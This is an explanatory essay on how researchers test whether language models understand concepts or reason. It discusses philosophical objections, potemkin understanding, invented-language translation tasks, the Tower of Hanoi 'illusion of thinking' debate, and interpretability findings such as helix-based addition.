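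Someone who measures capabilities can accept Searle's argument and keep testing. The man in the room could also answer 170 of 200 questions correctly, so reporting that score for a model doesn't imply that it understood the questions. The tester should avoid claiming that it did, and shouldn't pay for a harder test in the hope of answering Searle. A buyer who wants correct answers loses nothing if the model lacks understanding, because the man in the room would answer future questions as well as current ones.

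Block's objection is partly of this kind, since he thinks sensible replies can never *prove* intelligence. But he accepts that they are normally good evidence of it until we learn something that undermines them, such as that the man playing chess was copying grandmasters' moves. Testers can look for such things with the usual checks for contamination and shortcuts. They need those checks even if they never mention understanding, because a model that has stored the answers to 200 questions may fail on a new one.

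Bender and Koller's objection can be of either kind. If it predicts that text-only systems will fail a sensitive test, testers can try unfamiliar devices, practical emergencies, and questions that require matching words to pictures or actions, and success would count against the objection. But Bender and Koller also suggest that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as those trained on matched translations, we should conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be true, but if critics respond to every success this way, no test can count against their objection, and it becomes like Searle's.

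A tester can find out which kind of objection a critic has by asking, before the test, what result would change the critic's mind. If the critic names one, such as usable instructions for a catapult that nobody has described before, the tester can test for it. If no result would change the critic's mind, the two can still agree on what the model can do.

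## Testing whether correct answers come with understanding

Several research groups have designed tests whose results could change a critic's mind. They have asked models to define an idea and then use it, to write in invented languages, and to solve larger and larger versions of the same puzzle. Other researchers have looked inside models for the calculation that produces an answer.

### Competence and performance

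In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A student may do well in an exam without competence by cheating, or do badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models without assuming that models know anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

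Some researchers complain that people usually distinguish a model's performance from its ability only when it succeeds. Critics then look for a shortcut, as they should. But when a model fails, many conclude at once that it lacks the ability, although something unrelated may have caused the failure.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". The tester can ask the model which sentence is better English and have it reply 1 or 2, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, so a model may be sensitive to grammar and still answer questions about it incorrectly. Too little computation can also hide an ability. Given a sentence about someone who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big", one experimental model preferred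 "jars" after a few steps of internal calculation and the correct "glow sticks" after more.

Comparisons with people can go wrong for the same reason. An earlier study found that people beat language models on sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

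If a model's defenders can blame every failure on some obstacle, no result can count against its competence. They therefore have to predict that the model will do better once the tester removes the obstacle. In one dispute, models matched average people on puzzles about patterns in strings of letters but did worse when the researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. If Webb and colleagues are right, models that can run code should do much better on the shuffled version. If those models still fail, Lewis and Mitchell have the better explanation.

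### Abilities that don't look human

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's success because the model doesn't work the way people do, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A model with a general method for adding is competent at addition even if no person has ever added that way, whereas a model that looks up sums in a giant table isn't, because it fails on any sum missing from the table.

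Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. One might object that human thinking is the right standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. But if the definition of an ability includes how human brains carry it out, models lack the ability by definition, whatever experiments show.

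*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard. Linguists often treat people's grammatical mistakes as slips that don't reflect on their competence, but some expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with competence. A fair comparison would treat mistakes by people and models the same way.

These warnings rule out some bad arguments against models, but they are not evidence that any particular model has an ability. Testers still have to find out whether an unfamiliar method is general or a shortcut that works only on familiar questions.

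### Potemkin understanding

An exam tests a tiny share of the ways a student might have to use an idea. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is usually enough for people, because people misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake.

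To make this exact, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone set if, for every f in Fₕ,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f*

and no smaller set would do. In words, nobody who misreads the concept in a human way could answer all the keystone questions correctly. But a model might misread it in a way that no person would, and an interpretation outside Fₕ can agree with f* on every keystone question and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly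 judged that it didn't rhyme.

To measure how common this is, they used definitions as keystone questions. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Economics students wrote the game theory examples for the classification task, and the literary examples included competition poems published after the models' training data ended.

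The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers | Lowest and highest reported rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

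The first two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task. Guessing would get half the answers wrong, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. The doubling is defensible, but critics have complained that it makes the failures look worse than they are, and it makes the rates hard to compare. A reader who takes 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will think that models are worst at classifying, when they were wrong less often there than on the other tasks. Halving gives the share of wrong answers only for classification, since the other two rates were never doubled.

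A more serious weakness is the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes the models made, but they didn't measure how often people make them. Plenty of students memorise a definition and then can't apply it. Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. The examples of psychological bias were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists hired online decided which biases the posts showed.

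To address the objection that a definition alone is too easy a keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications. The models' results on further questions improved only modestly. This makes it less likely that the models had just recited definitions they couldn't use at all, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

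The formal definition also has trouble with slips. If a single wrong answer means that f differs from f*, then a poet who once miscounts a syllable has potemkin understanding of the haiku. Excluding such cases requires separating mistakes of performance from gaps in competence, which the error rates in the table don't do.

A further experiment helps somewhat to distinguish inconsistency from a strange but stable interpretation of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. If a model's interpretation were stable, its answers would match. The reported scores are double the rate of conflicting answers, so halving them gives an average rate of about 11%, with 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. For GPT-4o, inconsistency seems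 to be a large part of the problem.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. They call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a model that understands the concept can still misgrade an answer because of an arithmetic error. o3-mini misgraded 33% of the time but almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, so the two experiments probably measure different things.

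The safest conclusion is that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. A model that can explain sunk costs may still fail to spot them in a business plan. The rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and colleagues published their questions, so testers can try them on a current model, preferably alongside new questions that the model can't have seen.

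### Writing in languages that had never existed

A model that often misapplies ideas may still do more than repeat familiar sequences of words. To test this, Zimmerman and colleagues used their invented languages to make an instruction's meaning conflict with the patterns of ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs for every rule.

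One set of tasks tested whether models use unusual symbols merely because the prompt contains them. The first prompt asks for an ordinary English story. The second asks for the same but also lists letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presents those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in it. If models only echoed the prompt, the second and third prompts would produce similar text. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was zero with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. For Llama, the difference between the second and third prompts could have been due to chance.

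The translation tasks have answer keys. In one task, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second language, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies the endings will get every tense wrong. All the models' answers were closer to the key than random strings were.

The hardest translation task has about 17 rules, and the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the closest match to the key, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes matched the key exactly. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had medians of zero. To check for contamination, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found one, in unrelated contexts.

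Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning. A few clear successes are enough to support this, because an exact translation under 17 unfamiliar rules does not happen by luck. The conclusion also holds now that stronger models exist. They say they have not shown reasoning or understanding equivalent to a person's.

OLMo had scored 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and Llama had scored 93.0% on a test of science questions, yet both failed the hardest translation task. These results made Zimmerman and colleagues distrust benchmarks. They think many are used without evidence that success requires the ability they are supposed to measure.

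The case against benchmarks is weaker than the case for abstraction, because it relies on failures. The hardest task uses digits and punctuation in strange ways, which splits the text into far more tokens than English of the same length. OLMo may have followed the meaning of the rules but been unable to produce the right symbols. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that they can't tell from the outputs whether this happened. OLMo's failure still shows that a good IFEval score doesn't guarantee that a model can follow very unfamiliar instructions.

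### How to read a collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. They reported failures that many people took as proof that models can't reason.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least

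2ⁿ − 1

moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight, and with still more disks its accuracy fell to zero. The other models and puzzles showed the same kind of collapse. Near the point of collapse the models also reasoned for less time, though they had plenty of room left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

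Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment was at fault. In the River Crossing puzzle, clients and their bodyguards have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another client's bodyguard unless their own is there. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and marked every answer as a failure. But they also found that Claude failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible cases don't explain all the failures.

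Lawsen's other main objection is that listing every move takes too many tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks but not 13. But the models began having trouble at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". However, Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 50 moves, an error that stopping early wouldn't cause.

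Occasional slips could cause one. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

q^(2ⁿ − 1)

If q is 99%, the chance of a correct solution is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and almost nothing for ten. The model is equally reliable at every move, but the result looks like a sudden loss of ability. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, since Claude did much better than 73% with five disks. Its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew.

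Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen says there were too few trials to draw firm conclusions. This shows that a model can supply the method even when it can't list the moves. But the puzzle is a classic programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the program.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still failed at about eight disks. This is good evidence that answer length wasn't the only problem. It doesn't rule out slips, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right.

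On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model did well even with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. That takes 197 crossings, but they are easy because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back each time. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, a much smaller puzzle with very few solutions. So a puzzle's size is a poor measure of how hard it is for a model, and a long answer doesn't always lead to failure.

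Shojaee and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they were given it. That weakness matters to someone who wants a model to process 1,000 payments in the right order. It is much less clear that it shows an inability to reason, since few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Before drawing that conclusion, a tester should confirm that every item has a solution, find the first error in each answer, and let the model answer in another form.

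### What looking inside a model adds

Even a well-designed test of behaviour does not show how a model got its answers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two further kinds of evidence. Representational evidence concerns what information a model's internal activity contains. Mechanistic evidence concerns whether the model uses that information. Researchers can test this by changing the activity and seeing whether the answer changes.

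Suppose a model reads a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. Researchers can check whether the model's activity has separate records of where Maxi believes the chocolate is and where it really is. If they then change the recorded belief from blue to green and the model answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the record probably affects its answers.

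*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes how three language models add numbers. A language model represents each number internally as a long list of values. In these three models, the lists place the numbers along a helix, the shape of a spring. To add a and b, a model combines their helices into one for a + b and produces the answer from it.

A clock face with ten hours shows how turning can do addition. To find the last digit of 27 + 38, turn the hand to 7, which is 252 degrees, and then by another 8 hours, or 288 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5. The sum is indeed 65. A computer can combine the two angles with a standard formula from trigonometry:

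cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A clock face alone would not show how large a number is, but a helix also has a length, and position along it can represent the number's size.

In one model, the study found that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, a description based on this helix, with nine adjustable values, fitted the model's activity better than a general-purpose summary with 27. The researchers also copied activity from one calculation into another to find which parts of the model most affect the answer.

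A model that had only stored the answers to many sums would not need such a helix. The finding is therefore stronger evidence than correct answers alone that the model uses a method that should also work on new sums. It would be unreasonable, and an example of mechanistic chauvinism, to deny that a model can add on the grounds that children learn to do it differently.

But researchers disagree even about addition. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study by Nikankin and others, who found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each handle a narrow pattern of numbers. Both studies could be partly right. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that contain several methods for the same task, and one network in which memorised answers interfered with a general method it had already learned. So finding a good method inside a model doesn't show how much of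 the model's success comes from that method.

### Why this evidence doesn't yet reach reasoning

When a model adds two numbers, researchers know what to look for, because every correct method has to arrive at a + b. Reasoning covers many tasks, such as planning a journey or spotting a contradiction in a contract, and no single quantity has to appear in all of them. Freiesleben points out that the mechanisms found so far are for narrow tasks.

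Researchers need access to a model's internal values to change its activity, so most of this work uses small models. The developers of the leading models can study their own, but outsiders can't easily repeat the results. Another limit is that a program that reads information from a model's activity may have learned to work out the answer itself, or may find information that the model never uses.

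Researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves in the game of Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They found a record of the board in the model's internal activity, and when they changed a piece in that record, the model predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. Another model learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan to predict the next turn almost perfectly. But its performance collapsed when journeys included unlikely but valid detours, and the street map implied by its predictions contained many impossible streets. The taxi model would have passed a test of ordinary journeys without having a coherent map of the city.

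### When "understands" would be the best explanation

Van Duijn and colleagues consider an ability well supported when the model's behaviour holds up under changes to the task, its internal activity contains the relevant information, and the model uses that information. The studies of definitions and puzzles suggest further criteria.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose a model can define the concept, find the equilibria in newly written games, and invent games with exactly two. It still finds exactly two in those games the next day, and it does as well when the tester describes games in an invented notation. It fails on some games, such as very large ones, but succeeds on them once it can use a calculator. Suppose also that researchers find a record of each player's best choice inside the model, and that when they change this record, the model's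 answer changes as game theory predicts.

No single result here would show that the model understands what a Nash equilibrium is. The model could have memorised the definition, and a record of best choices might play only a small part in its answers. Together, though, the results would be hard to explain without saying that it understands the concept. A sceptic would have to explain each result separately, such as by stored answers for one and a lucky pattern for another, and would have no reason to expect the model to solve the next unfamiliar game.

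Some people could accept all the results and the prediction about the next game, and still refuse to say that the model understands. Searle would say that the experiments only reveal more of the program. Others think that understanding requires conscious experience or an intention to mean something, and a record of best choices in a game is evidence of neither. Van Duijn and colleagues think the philosophical dispute is partly about words, and that part would remain even if researchers knew exactly how the model worked.
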